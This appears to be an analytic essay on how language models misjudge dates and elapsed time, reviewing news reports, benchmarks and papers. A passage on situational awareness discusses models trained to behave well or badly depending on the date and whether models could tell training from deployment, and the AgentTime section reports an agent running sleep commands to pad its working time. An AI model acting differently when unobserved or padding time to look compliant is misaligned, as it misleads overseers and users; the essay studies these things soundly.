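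Mistaking the date can affect a model's output as well as its reasoning. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user describes using Gemini in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, to convert a website. The model offered to add references for some statements about a war, but every link it added was dead. It explained that it had taken 2026 to be in the future. The Gemini chat service gave the same user several good, current links. A model's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence, but the difference between the two products suggests that the prompt and tools around a model matter as much as its weights.

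### "Is 2027 next year?"

In January 2026 several systems failed a question that requires only knowing the current year and adding one. The first reports concerned AI Overviews, the summaries Google puts above its search results. Mint's *Google's AI overview says 2026 is next year. Elon Musk reacts* describes the feature still treating 2025 as the current year on 6 January. About a week later, Landymore (2026) tried the question on several systems in *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027*. Android Authority (2025) had reported a similar mistake in May 2025.

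| Reported | System | Current year it gave | Next year it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | AI Overviews | 2024 | not asked |
| 6 January 2026 | AI Overviews | 2025 | 2026 |
| Mid-January 2026 | AI Overviews | 2026 | 2028 |
| Mid-January 2026 | ChatGPT 5.2, free version | 2026 | not 2027, then corrected to 2027 |
| Mid-January 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2026 | not 2027, then corrected to 2027 |
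| Mid-January 2026 | Gemini 3 | not reported | 2027 |

The table includes different kinds of error. On 6 January, AI Overviews had the wrong current year but correctly added one to it. By the middle of the month, it could give the right year and still produce the impossible sequence 2026, 2028, 2027. That answer contained the claim that 2027 is "two years away", which was true throughout 2025. The system may have combined a sentence from an older web page with a current date from its prompt.

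The date was available to Claude when it made its mistake. It first answered that 2027 is not next year, then gave the date as Thursday 15 January 2026 and corrected the contradiction. A model writes one token at a time, so the first word of an answer comes before any reasoning spelled out in the answer. For most of the time covered by its training data, "no" was the right first word, and the date affected the answer only after Claude had written it out. This explanation fits the transcript, but nobody has tested it by asking the model to state the date first.

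In the May 2025 case, AI Overviews gave the right day and month but the wrong year. A model cannot get today's day and month from its weights, so some outside source must have supplied them, and that source would normally have included the year. If so, the model replaced the correct year with an earlier one. Android Authority reported that Google corrected the answer within two days, and a Google spokesperson said the company uses such examples to update its systems. A similar error still occurred seven months later.

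The problem continued after it drew attention in January. AIChief's *Google AI's Temporal Glitch Confuses 2027 for Next Year*, a summary of a later article in The Verge, reports that AI Overviews still sometimes placed 2027 two years away. By then the feature was citing old Instagram and Reddit posts that made fun of the same wrong answer. A search-based system can pick up its own past errors in this way from posts that repeat them as jokes.

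The evidence about models in late 2026 is thinner. According to a September copy of its prompt templates on the site Tabbit, Google advises developers to give Gemini 3 Flash its cutoff of January 2025 and the instruction "Remember it is 2026 this year." The template also requires the model to use the supplied date when it writes search queries. Google would have little reason to recommend these instructions if the date alone were enough. In the same month, Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?* informally tested a related but different problem, how stale ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were even with search on. Neither source measures how often the newest models go wrong.

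### Using a known cutoff to date an article

Gemini 3 noticed that Karpathy's articles described events missing from its training data, and concluded that the articles were fake. A model could instead infer that such articles date from after its training ended. A later version of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) added a small experiment that tested whether GPT-4 could make this inference.

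The March 2023 version of GPT-4 received the first three paragraphs of each of 10 CNN articles, some from 2020 and some from 2023. Before each excerpt came the question "Could this text be part of your pre-training data?", with no worked examples. GPT-4 answered all 10 correctly, often explaining that its training data ended in September 2021 and that the article came from before or after that date. Guessing would get all 10 right once in 1,024 attempts, hence the reported p-value of less than 0.001.

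Ngo and colleagues then removed all date information from the articles. GPT-4 now made one mistake, gave three ambiguous answers and got the other six right. In some cases it reasoned from the content, for example that a person in the article had held a different job before September 2021. This condition is more interesting because the model had to date the events from its own knowledge, but the statistical evidence is much weaker. Guessing would get at least six of seven clear answers right about 6% of the time. If the ambiguous answers count as failures, guessing would do at least as well 38% of the time.

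The articles were also easy to tell apart by date. The 2020 articles were about nine months or more older than the cutoff, and the 2023 articles were at least 15 months newer. Articles from the summer and autumn of 2021 would have shown how precisely GPT-4 could apply the cutoff.

Ngo and colleagues caution that OpenAI may have put the cutoff in a hidden prompt or in the fine-tuning data. They say that using self-knowledge without such help would be a stronger ability, which their experiment doesn't necessarily show. They still count the result as situational awareness, by which they mean using facts about oneself and one's circumstances when choosing an action, because the model had to apply the cutoff to a new article. That seems fair, since the task required the model to compare two dates, not just recall its cutoff.

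They ran the test out of concern for safety, because a model that could distinguish training from real use might behave well only during training. The experiment covers just one step of this, which is whether GPT-4 can recognise text from outside its *pre-training* data. It does not test whether the model can recognise that all training has finished, or whether it would behave differently if it could. The paper cites work by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who deliberately trained models to behave well or badly depending on the calendar date. In the largest models, that behaviour often survived later safety training. Since models can be trained to change their behaviour based on the date, it is reasonable to ask whether they could also learn to do so by accident.

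### The December claim

In late 2023 many users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy, giving shorter answers and refusing to finish tasks. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* quotes OpenAI's response that the change "certainly isn't intentional" and that the company was looking into it. One popular theory, the winter break hypothesis, was that the model had learned from human writing that people do less work in December, and that the date in its system prompt led it to do less too.

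Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal data company UniCourt, tested the idea. In a post reproduced by Willison (2023), he describes giving GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task through OpenAI's API, with a system prompt that set the month as either May or December. He collected 477 responses for each month. They averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, and a t-test gave p < 2.28 × 10⁻⁷. If the month made no difference to the average length, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in four million experiments.

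Lynch's post does not give the spread of the lengths, but the reported numbers are enough to estimate it.

1. The difference is 4,298 − 4,086 = 212 characters, which is 4.9% of the May average.
2. With 477 responses in each group, a two-sided p-value of 2.28 × 10⁻⁷ corresponds to a *t* of about 5.2. This means that the difference is 5.2 times its standard error, so the standard error is about 41 characters.
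3. For two groups of equal size *n*, the standard error is the standard deviation times √(2/*n*). The standard deviation of a single response is therefore about 41 ÷ √(2/477), or 630 characters.
4. The effect is 212 ÷ 630, or about 0.34 standard deviations.

A difference of a third of a standard deviation is small for any single response. If the lengths are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen December response would be shorter than a randomly chosen May response only about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the month had no effect.

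The effect is also too small to explain the complaints. Users would hardly notice answers that were 5% shorter, and a difference in length does not explain refusals. The timing is wrong as well. According to BestHub's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?*, the complaints began after OpenAI's developer event on 6 November, when the date in the prompt was still in November. Changes to the model are a simpler explanation. Earlier research from Stanford and Berkeley, cited by CIO Dive, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had become significantly worse over time in some cases. Lynch's result could still be real, but it would not explain the laziness.

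### Why a replication could miss the effect

Several people tried and failed to reproduce the result, including Ian Arawjo, then a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, who found no significant difference. A failed replication is informative only if it was large enough to detect the effect. The table gives the chance that a new experiment would reach p < 0.05 if the true effect were exactly 0.34 standard deviations.

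| Responses per month | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| 30 | 25% |
| 50 | 38% |
| 80 | 56% |
| 100 | 66% |
| 140 | 80% |
| 200 | 92% |
| 477 | over 99.9% |

With 80 responses per month, a replication would miss a real effect almost half the time. These figures are probably optimistic, because widely shared results tend to overstate the true effect. The 95% confidence interval around Lynch's difference runs from about 130 to 290 characters. If the true difference were about 130 characters, even 100 responses per month would detect it less than a third of the time.

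BestHub also reports a repeat of the test with a p-value of about 0.089, which missed the usual threshold. "Failed to replicate" could describe a result that supports Lynch's claim or one that seriously weakens it, depending on the sample size. With about 50 responses per month, an experiment that found exactly Lynch's effect would give a p-value of about 0.09. With 477 per month, the same p-value would imply a difference of only about 70 characters, a third of what he found.

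Other tests of folk advice about prompts have a similar problem. minimaxir (2024) tested whether offering ChatGPT a tip improves its writing by generating 100 stories with a version of gpt-3.5-turbo. To keep the model from reciting familiar text, the prompt asked for a story combining AI, Taylor Swift, McDonald's and beach volleyball. 100 responses would be plenty to detect a large effect, but a comparison of two groups of 100 would miss an effect as small as Lynch's about one time in three.

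### How serious is the normality objection?

DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports that Arawjo also objected to the t-test, because its textbook derivation assumes normally distributed data and the lengths of ChatGPT's responses are not normally distributed. He is probably right about the lengths. But the test compares averages, and the average length of many independent responses is close to normally distributed even when the individual lengths are not.

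Skewness, a measure of how lopsided a distribution is, indicates how large the problem is. It is 0 for a normal distribution and 2 for the exponential distribution, which is very lopsided. Averaging *n* independent values divides the skewness by √*n*. Even if response lengths were as lopsided as the exponential distribution, the average of 477 of them would have a skewness of 2/√477, or about 0.09. Most of this would cancel when Lynch subtracted one average from the other, because the two groups were the same size and presumably had a similar shape.

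The exact p-value of 2.28 × 10⁻⁷ is still unreliable, because the normal approximation is least accurate for such extreme values, but no plausible amount of skew would bring it near 0.05. A few enormous outliers could distort the averages, though the maximum response length limits this. A rank-based test such as the Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the order of the lengths, would be a worthwhile check. Skew would matter more in a small replication, where the averages have less chance to even out.

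The larger weaknesses are in the design. Lynch used one prompt, one model and two months. His 954 responses give a precise measurement for that prompt but almost no evidence about other tasks. Any change to a prompt can shift a model's output a little, so replacing "May" with an unrelated word might also have changed the average by 200 characters. If the two dates were in the same year, December was also seven months further from the training cutoff, and the model could have responded to that distance rather than to the season. If all the May requests ran before the December ones, a change on OpenAI's servers in between could also have produced the difference.

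### A test that would settle it

A better experiment would treat the prompt, and not the response, as the main unit. Suppose a researcher uses *P* prompts and collects *n* responses to each prompt for each of two months. Let σ be the standard deviation of lengths within one prompt and month, and τ the standard deviation of the true May–December difference from one prompt to another. The standard error of the average difference is then

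√[(τ² + 2σ²/*n*) / *P*].

Lynch's calculation covers only the second term, with *P* = 1, which gives 41 characters. Nobody has measured τ, but suppose it is 200 characters. The standard error for a claim about prompts in general would then be √(200² + 41²), or 204 characters. A difference of 212 would be barely larger than its standard error, and more responses to the same prompt would not help. Using 48 prompts, with 10 responses to each per month, would take 960 responses, almost the same total, and reduce the standard error to about 50.

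The full test could use 100 programming tasks drawn at random from a large collection, with 10 responses to each task for each month given to the model as the current date. The researcher would fix the model version and settings, send the requests in random order, and repeat the set with dates from several years, including years before the training cutoff. If December responses were shorter in every year, the season would be the likely cause. A steady change in length from earlier to later dates would instead suggest that distance from the cutoff was the cause.

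It is just as important to run the same prompts with a placebo, replacing the date with a meaningless line such as "Workstation 5" or "Workstation 12", using twelve different numbers. If the workstation numbers changed response length as much as the months did, the differences between months would only reflect the model's general sensitivity to wording. Running the prompts with no added line would show whether December shortens the responses or May lengthens them.

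Before collecting any data, the researcher would publish a plan with one main outcome measure, for instance the percentage difference in response length between December and the average of the other eleven months. Percentages are better than character counts because some tasks need much longer answers than others. The plan should also include rules for handling refusals and cut-off responses, and a check that the code works, because shorter code can be just as good and a model may write fewer comments without doing less of the task. If the values of σ and τ above are about right, one year's set of 12,000 responses would be enough to detect a true difference of about 2% four times out of five.

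Stating the outcome in advance also prevents researchers from comparing months until they find a striking result. Twelve months make 66 possible pairs, and with a threshold of 0.05, about three of them would look significant even if the month had no effect. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.00076 for 66 pairs. Lynch's p-value is well below that, so the problem with his result is not multiple testing. Multiple testing would be a problem if someone repeated the test on ten models with several measures of effort and reported only the combination that gave a significant result, so the plan should list every model and measure and divide the threshold accordingly.

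## Noticing that time has passed and deciding to check a clock

A date in the prompt is correct when the software writes it, but a conversation can stay open for weeks. If a user asks about a flight on Monday and returns to the same conversation on Friday, the model receives Friday's message right after its Monday answer, often with nothing to mark the gap. A model that was given the correct date at the start of a conversation can therefore still give advice that is four days out of date.

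### Why a model has no running clock

A language model computes only while it processes a message or writes a reply. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) calls this the active state and the rest of the time standby. During standby the service may store the conversation, but the model is not running, so it cannot track how much time passes. It therefore has to get the elapsed time from a timestamp or a clock tool, or estimate it from the text.

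Wang and colleagues write the estimate as

elapsed time = number of tokens × seconds per token.

A model could estimate how much time has passed by multiplying the number of tokens by the time each takes to write. For example, 500 tokens at 0.02 seconds each take 10 seconds. This method is nearly useless for the user's messages, because a user can spend ten minutes on one sentence or paste a long report in a second. It is more promising for the model's own output, since a given model on given hardware writes at a fairly steady speed.

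However, the text does not contain that speed. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds through an online service with network delays, or 20 seconds on a home computer. A model that counted its tokens perfectly could therefore still misjudge the elapsed time by a factor of five. Some companies also offer the same model at several speeds.

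### Estimating time from the amount of text

Wang and colleagues propose the token-time hypothesis, which is that models treat tokens as units of time and infer real time from the amount of text. In their main test, a model read two conversations with replies of very different lengths and judged which reply had taken longer to generate. The test used 300 pairs of conversations, and guessing would score 50%. In the text-only version, the model was told in the prompt that the same model had written both replies at a constant speed.

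Other versions added token counts or a log of start and end times. In two of them, the log was misleading because it showed the longer reply as the faster one, but the correct answer was still the one in the log. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Text only | Token counts | Matching log | Misleading log | Misleading log and token counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.7 | 99.4 | 76.8 | 47.7 | 16.3 |
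| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.8 | 92.7 | 80.9 | 26.8 | 12.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.3 | 99.9 | 93.5 | 74.0 | 40.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.8 | 99.9 | 96.6 | 82.5 | 48.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B | 87.9 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 98.0 | 94.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 91.5 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.1 |

The first two columns show that models associate longer text with longer writing time, which is not the same as perceiving time. Other models wrote the replies, both replies were in the prompt, and the instructions left length as the only basis for an answer. A person who had never used a chatbot would probably do well on this task too.

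In the last column, the two small models mostly chose the longer reply even though the log included times. Llama 3.3 70B cited the times as its reason in 93% of its answers, but only 43% of those answers were right. Only the last two models, which developers had trained to reason at length before answering, nearly always followed the log.

Wang and colleagues ran two further experiments to test whether models write less when time is short. Across 2,017 questions from three test sets, adding a line such as "I'm in a big hurry right now" shortened the answers by an average of 11%, 8% and 6%, with little loss of accuracy. They point out that this may only reflect a learned link between the words "quick" and "brief".

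In the other experiment, a model had to find a bomb on a grid of 64 squares before a 300-second countdown ended, and every token it wrote used up time. The prompt displayed the remaining seconds at every step, so the experiment measured how models respond to a clock they can read. Two of the four models clearly wrote less per step as the countdown fell, but all four wrote more per step on average than in a version with no time limit.

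Garikaparthi tested whether language models can estimate how long their own work takes. GPT-5, GPT-4o and two small open models estimated their times for 68 tasks, such as writing code or summarising a text, most of which took well under a minute. GPT-5's median estimate before starting was 6.1 times the actual time, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Their estimates rose somewhat with the actual times (correlations of 0.55 and 0.35), while those of the open models showed no significant relation. Estimates made after finishing a task were not much better. GPT-4o typically estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8 seconds.

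GPT-5's low score on one of Garikaparthi's tests is weaker evidence than it looks. On 11 pairs of tasks chosen so that the harder-sounding task was faster, GPT-5 correctly picked the slower one only twice. Guessing would produce a score that low about 3% of the time, but Garikaparthi tested four models, and the chance that at least one would score that low by guessing is about 12%. Together the four got 18 of 44 right, which is not far from half. The paired times were also close, for example 9.4 and 10.1 seconds. In an earlier round with randomly chosen pairs, whose times often differed by a factor of two or more, the models were almost always right. This agrees with Wang's first experiment. Models can often tell a long job from a short one, but they can't reliably estimate the difference in seconds.

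Newer agents do much better, mainly because they can find recorded times. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents how long they had spent on 23 tasks they had just finished. The agents were GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, both from OpenAI and running in its Codex software, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, running in Claude Code. When Sol had the full session record, its answers were typically off by a factor of only 1.07. The record contained timestamps and tool-call durations, and the agents often searched it for them.

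When the researchers removed these cues, Sol's typical error grew to a factor of 5.4 and the other two agents' to about 2.6. Astra at first gave no number in 29 of 46 replies and had to be asked again, while Sol always gave one. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from short science questions with little visible work. On the other tasks, all three agents' estimates were within a factor of about two, so they could probably judge the time roughly from what they had done.

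This test of the token-time hypothesis is confounded because the researchers removed the models' hidden reasoning along with the time cues. That reasoning makes up most of the tokens on a science question, so a model that could estimate time from tokens would have had few left to base its estimate on.

### Deciding whether old information is still good

A model with timestamps doesn't have to estimate anything, but it still has to decide whether the gap matters. An airline's baggage rules will probably be the same after an hour, whereas a share price will not. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, built a dataset called TicToc to compare these decisions with people's. (This is not the group behind *Dated Data*.)

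TicToc covers 76 scenarios, of which 29 change slowly, 25 at a medium pace and 22 quickly. GPT-4o wrote conversations for each scenario from handmade examples. In each one, an assistant looks something up or takes an action with a tool, and the user later asks a question that depends on the earlier result. After automatic and manual checks, 1,864 conversations remained. Cheng and colleagues gave each of them three versions that differed only in the gap before the last question. The average gaps were:

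| Scenario | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes slowly | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Changes at a medium pace | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| Changes quickly | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

At least five people rated each of the resulting 5,592 cases from 0 (the assistant should answer directly) to 3 (it should call the tool again), choosing 1 or 2 if they were unsure but leaned one way. Cheng and colleagues kept only the 3,016 cases with an average rating below 0.5 or above 2.5, so the models' mistakes were on cases that people found clear.

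The paper's main text has these thresholds backwards. It says that an average below 0.5 means people preferred the tool, although a direct answer scores 0 and a tool call scores 3. The appendix on training gives the right order. The error is probably only in the wording. If the researchers had also reversed the labels when scoring the models, the correct value of every score *x* would be 100 − *x*, and adding timestamps would have made the larger models worse at judging when to check.

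The main measure is the normalised alignment rate, or NAR:

NAR = ½ × (share of tool cases where the model called the tool + share of direct-answer cases where it did not).

Suppose people preferred the tool in 100 cases and a direct answer in 200. A model that calls the tool in 60 of the first group and 60 of the second has an NAR of ½ × (60% + 70%) = 65%. A model that never calls the tool agrees with people in 200 of the 300 cases (67%), but its NAR is ½ × (0% + 100%) = 50%, the same as guessing, because its choice doesn't depend on the question.

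Without timestamps, the three versions of a conversation were identical, so it is unsurprising that most of the 18 models scored close to 50% and the best just above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%. Also stating the gap outright ("2 minutes passed") helped only a few models, by at most four percentage points, so arithmetic was not the main problem.

The timestamps made most models call tools more often, whether or not people saw a need. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when the time gaps were similar. The models may have treated the number of messages as a rough sign that information was old.

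The written reasoning of Alibaba's Qwen3 models suggests that they mostly overlooked the time. Fewer than 4% of their reasoning texts included a timestamp, and at most 16% contained any common word about time. In a quarter of all cases, the 1.7B model decided in its reasoning to answer directly but then called the tool anyway. These cases accounted for 61% of its unnecessary calls. The larger models did this in about 2% of cases.

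Telling models to be aware of elapsed time had almost no effect. A longer prompt with example rules helped some advanced reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, but did little for most others. Cheng and colleagues then trained five open models of up to 8 billion parameters with direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred response more likely relative to a rejected one. After training on 50 scenarios, all five models improved greatly on the other 26.

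The test scenarios were new, so the models had not just memorised answers. But the same process generated the training and test scenarios, and the time gaps in both clustered around the same few lengths. The result shows that even small models can learn to use timestamps for this decision, but not how well the skill would carry over to ordinary conversations.

### Coming back after the appointment

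TicToc scores only the decision to call a tool. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) also examined what models did with the time once they had it. In a typical case, a user books a medical check-up for 6 May, and the assistant's notes include instructions to fast beforehand and bring a form. The user returns later and asks how to plan the evening. If it is 5 May, the assistant should help the user prepare. If it is 5 June, the appointment date has passed, so the assistant should neither suggest preparation nor assume that the user went.

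Su and colleagues kept the history and notes fixed and changed only the time on a simulated clock, which the models could call as a tool. They collected 940 responses from five models, using made-up conversations in Chinese. Another language model judged whether each answer treated the event as still to come, and a second judge agreed with it in 366 of 379 cases.

The four models with visible reasoning called the clock in 157 of 168 cases when the user's message contained no date, but in only 30 of 168 when it did. They were evidently not calling it automatically at the start of every reply. The fifth model, qwen3-vl-plus, called the clock in 1 of 42 cases without a date.

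The table shows how often each model still treated the event as upcoming 30 or 120 days after it was due. For the third column, the researchers inserted a completed clock call before the model started writing. For the last, they stated today's date, the date of the event and whether that date had passed.

| Model | No date, clock available | Date in the message | Clock result inserted | Relation stated |
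|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 27 of 38 | 0 of 37 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 22 of 26 | 17 of 27 | 21 of 38 | 0 of 38 |
| hy3 | 5 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 0 of 37 | 0 of 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0 of 21 | 0 of 26 | 0 of 37 | 0 of 38 |
| qwen3-vl-plus | 25 of 26 | 2 of 28 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 38 |
| All | 73 of 124 | 32 of 132 | 48 of 188 | 0 of 189 |

The models failed in two ways. Qwen3-vl-plus did not fetch the time, and giving it the date solved nearly the whole problem. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5 nearly always fetched the time but still advised people to prepare for events that were over. These two would score highly on a test that counted clock calls, although their advice was often no better than Qwen3-vl-plus's.

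Su and colleagues examined 346 responses with visible reasoning in which the model had the current time but not the stated relation. In 342 of them, the reasoning said that the event's date had passed, but in 116 of those, about a third, the final answer still treated the event as upcoming. In the check-up example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reasoned on 5 June that 6 May was a month ago, then told the user to write down the details of the 6 May appointment, go to bed early and try again tomorrow.

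Two of the four models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5, produced 111 of the 116 cases, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced none. The notes also made the mistake easier to make, because they included the user's old plan to rest tonight and carry on tomorrow, and the new question was about tonight. Models sometimes repeated that plan almost word for word. With the clock result inserted, stale advice rose from 18 of 93 cases after 30 days to 30 of 93 after 120 days.

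Su and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is working out how the two dates relate, because the error disappeared when the input stated the relation. But their own reasoning data suggests otherwise, since the models had usually worked out the relation already. A statement in the input may simply influence the answer more than the same fact in the model's reasoning. Changing the question had a similar effect. When the user asked for advice *as of* a named date after the event, none of 69 answers treated the event as upcoming. Phan and Nguyen found much the same advantage for a date in the question when they asked about Vietnamese provinces.

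About half of the answers that stated the relation (102 of 189) used words associated with having completed the event, although nothing in the record showed whether the user had attended. An answer that assumes attendance, for example by congratulating the user, is wrong if they missed the event. The count is crude because it also includes hedged phrases, such as a question about whether the event happened.

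### Working for the time requested

Stronger agents can also make poor use of a clock. In the main experiment of *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told the three agents to work on each of 222 tasks for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. The agents could check the time at any point. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%.

Fable often checked the clock too late. In one run, it had 75 seconds for a chemistry question but reasoned for 10 minutes before its first check. It then wrote that it was checking the time to pace itself, and answered after 15 minutes. No signal interrupts a model while it reasons, so a clock helps only if the model stops to call it.

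Astra sometimes filled the requested time by waiting instead of working. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a sleep command. Astra was also much worse at predicting how long a task would take than at stopping on time. Its predictions were typically off by a factor of 2.9, while its running times typically differed from the requested durations by a factor of 1.2. It seems to have learned to check a clock rather than to judge how long its work takes.

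### What training on time gaps changes

*TIME* (Das, 2026) tested a broader range of reactions to time with TIMEBench, a benchmark of 77 short conversations with timestamps. Some contain a long silence or an approaching deadline, and others an impossible date or a clock that runs backwards. To pass, a model must react suitably, for example by pointing out the impossible date. TIMEBench is unrelated to the older benchmark TimeBench.

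Das trained Qwen3 models of four sizes to notice such cues and to reason briefly when one appeared. The scores are out of 100.

| Model size | Before training, reasoning off | Before training, reasoning on | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 17.5 | 30.1 | 52.6 |
| 8B | 21.6 | 33.0 | 59.9 |
| 14B | 29.5 | 34.4 | 64.8 |
| 32B | 31.8 | 37.4 | 64.8 |

After training, the smallest model scored higher than the largest model had before training. The 32B model's score rose from 37.4 to 42.5 after a first stage that focused mostly on format, then to 56.9 after a second stage that included time gaps between messages. Four of the seven conversation types did not appear in training, so some of the improvement carried over to new kinds of cue.

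These results call for caution, however, because Das developed the test alongside the training method, used a single family of models and relied on one AI judge, GPT-5.2. According to Su and colleagues, TIMEBench gives credit if the model shows awareness of time in either its reasoning or its reply. If so, a model could pass by noting that a deadline is over, even if it then gives advice for meeting it.

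*Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that training helps. It reports that existing models do not adapt their reasoning to a time budget, and that supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning makes them better at it.

Another difficulty is remembering to act at a certain time without being asked. Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, adapted a psychological test called Virtual Week, in which people play through several days of a board game while remembering to do errands. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) describes the version for agents as seven simulated days with 80 decisions. An agent has to remember an intention and act on it only when the right moment or event arrives. In TicToc and Su's study, by contrast, the user's question gives the model a cue to consider the time.

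### Do clock calls count as untrained?

The 157 clock calls in Su's study are poor evidence of an untrained ability. The researchers put the clock in the list of tools, so the models did not have to think of it or find it. The exact tool may have been new to them, but that is the weakest sense of "untrained". Developers train current models as agents, and a central part of that training is calling listed functions to get missing information. Some developers train on thousands of tools, and at least one of those tools probably returned the time.

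The drop from 157 calls to 30 when the date was supplied is more impressive, because it shows that the models responded to whether they had the date. But developers also train models to decide when a call is necessary. Qwen3-vl-plus had the same tool and question but almost never used the tool, so offering a clock is not enough to make a model check it. Differences in training are a likely reason, but the study cannot isolate them because, unlike the others, this model also showed no reasoning.

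The *AgentTime* results also suggest that training matters. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Astra and Fable in each other's software on a smaller set of tasks, most of the difference in how closely the models followed the requested time came from the model rather than the software. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning on tasks with time instructions could produce this skill, and that timestamped tool calls in the training data could teach agents how long tools usually take, but they did not test either idea. Wang and colleagues likewise leave open which stage of training teaches models to associate text length with time.

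TicToc tested models that had already learned to call tools. Most were poor at judging when an earlier result had expired, but the models improved greatly after training on that decision. General tool training seems to transfer well to fetching a date that is plainly missing, but much less well to noticing that old information needs checking.

A stronger test would use a model with public training data, such as OLMo. Researchers could remove every example of a clock or date function from its tool training, retrain the model, and offer it a clock. They would then measure how often it called the clock when the date was missing and whether its advice changed with the clock's reading.

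## Using a tool from its description alone

The clock in Su's study is about the simplest tool a model can call, because the model only has to write the clock's name. Most tools also need inputs, and a model that has never seen a tool has to work out from the description what the inputs are and how to fill them in. Developers rely on this ability whenever they connect a model to an internal company service that no training set contains.

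### From a description to a call

Suppose a fruit warehouse offers a model this invented tool:

```
reserve_bay: Reserves a cold-storage bay.
  crates (integer): number of crates
  temp (integer): temperature in tenths of a degree Celsius
  start_day (integer): first day, counted from the coming Monday (Monday = 0)
```

A user asks it to store 40 crates of pears at 1.5 degrees from Wednesday of next week. The correct call is:

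```
{"name": "reserve_bay", "arguments": {"crates": 40, "temp": 15, "start_day": 2}}
```

The model has no stored knowledge of `reserve_bay`, but it can copy the names of the tool and its arguments from the definition in the prompt. The model has also learned the form of the call, because pre-training text contains huge numbers of function definitions followed by calls, and manuals followed by sample commands. It still has to match the request to the arguments. It can copy the 40, but it has to multiply 1.5 by ten and turn Wednesday into a number.

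Choosing a tool comes down to token probabilities. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, calculate the probability that a model calls tool *a* as

*P*(*a*) = *P*(open) × *P*(name of *a*) ÷ (sum of *P*(name) over all listed tools),

where *P*(open) is the probability of the tokens that begin a call. The probability of answering without a tool is 1 − *P*(open). If *P*(open) is 0.8 and `reserve_bay` has three quarters of the probability among the listed names, the model calls it 60% of the time. A model can therefore be too eager or too reluctant to call tools even if it always picks the right one, and training can change one of these without improving the other.

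The model can also get the arguments wrong. If it writes 1.5 for `temp`, the software rejects the call because it expects an integer, and the model can try again. The model might also write 3 for `start_day` when it means Wednesday, because many programs number the days from Monday = 1. This mistake would be worse because the software would accept the call and reserve the bay from Thursday, and the model would probably tell the user that it had booked Wednesday. In Hsieh's cloud experiment, gpt-3.5-turbo's mistaken `-P` option similarly came from a familiar command.

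### Toolformer and GPT4Tools

In early work, a model usually needed either worked examples in its prompt or training on the tools before it could use them. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) used training, but the model produced most of the training data itself.

1. The researchers wrote a few sample calls for each of five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a Wikipedia search and a question-answering system.
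2. With these samples in its prompt, GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, inserted possible calls into ordinary web text.
3. Software ran the calls, and the researchers kept those whose results made the text that followed easier to predict.
4. They fine-tuned GPT-J on the text with the remaining calls in it.

The test in the third step was

*L*⁻ − *L*⁺ ≥ τ.

*L*⁺ measures how badly the model predicts the next few tokens when it has the call and its result. *L*⁻ is the lower of two values of the same measure, one with the call but not its result and one with neither. The threshold τ varied by tool. A question about the length of the Nile, placed just before the text stated it, scored 2.08. The filter was imperfect, since a search for "Fast train success" scored 0.92 although it only found a page about a 1971 pop single.

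The trained model did much better with its tools than without them. On three sets of arithmetic word problems, it solved 40.4%, 29.4% and 44.0% with tools, but 14.8%, 6.3% and 15.0% when the researchers blocked its calls. On questions such as what day of the week it was 30 days ago, the calendar helped raise its score from 5.9% to 27.3%.

These tests were zero-shot, because the prompts contained no examples of tool use. But the model had practised with the same five tools in training, so the tests did not measure how well it could use unfamiliar ones. Schick and colleagues also made the model start a call whenever the token that opens one was among its ten most likely next tokens, not only when it was the most likely. On one set of questions, this raised the share of answers with a call from 8.5% to 100%. The main results therefore do not fully support the paper's claim that the model decides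 for itself when to use a tool.

Schick and colleagues also trained four smaller models. Tools generally began to help at about 775 million parameters, although models below that size got some benefit from the Wikipedia search. None of the models learned to pass one tool's result to another, because the training data contained no examples of this.

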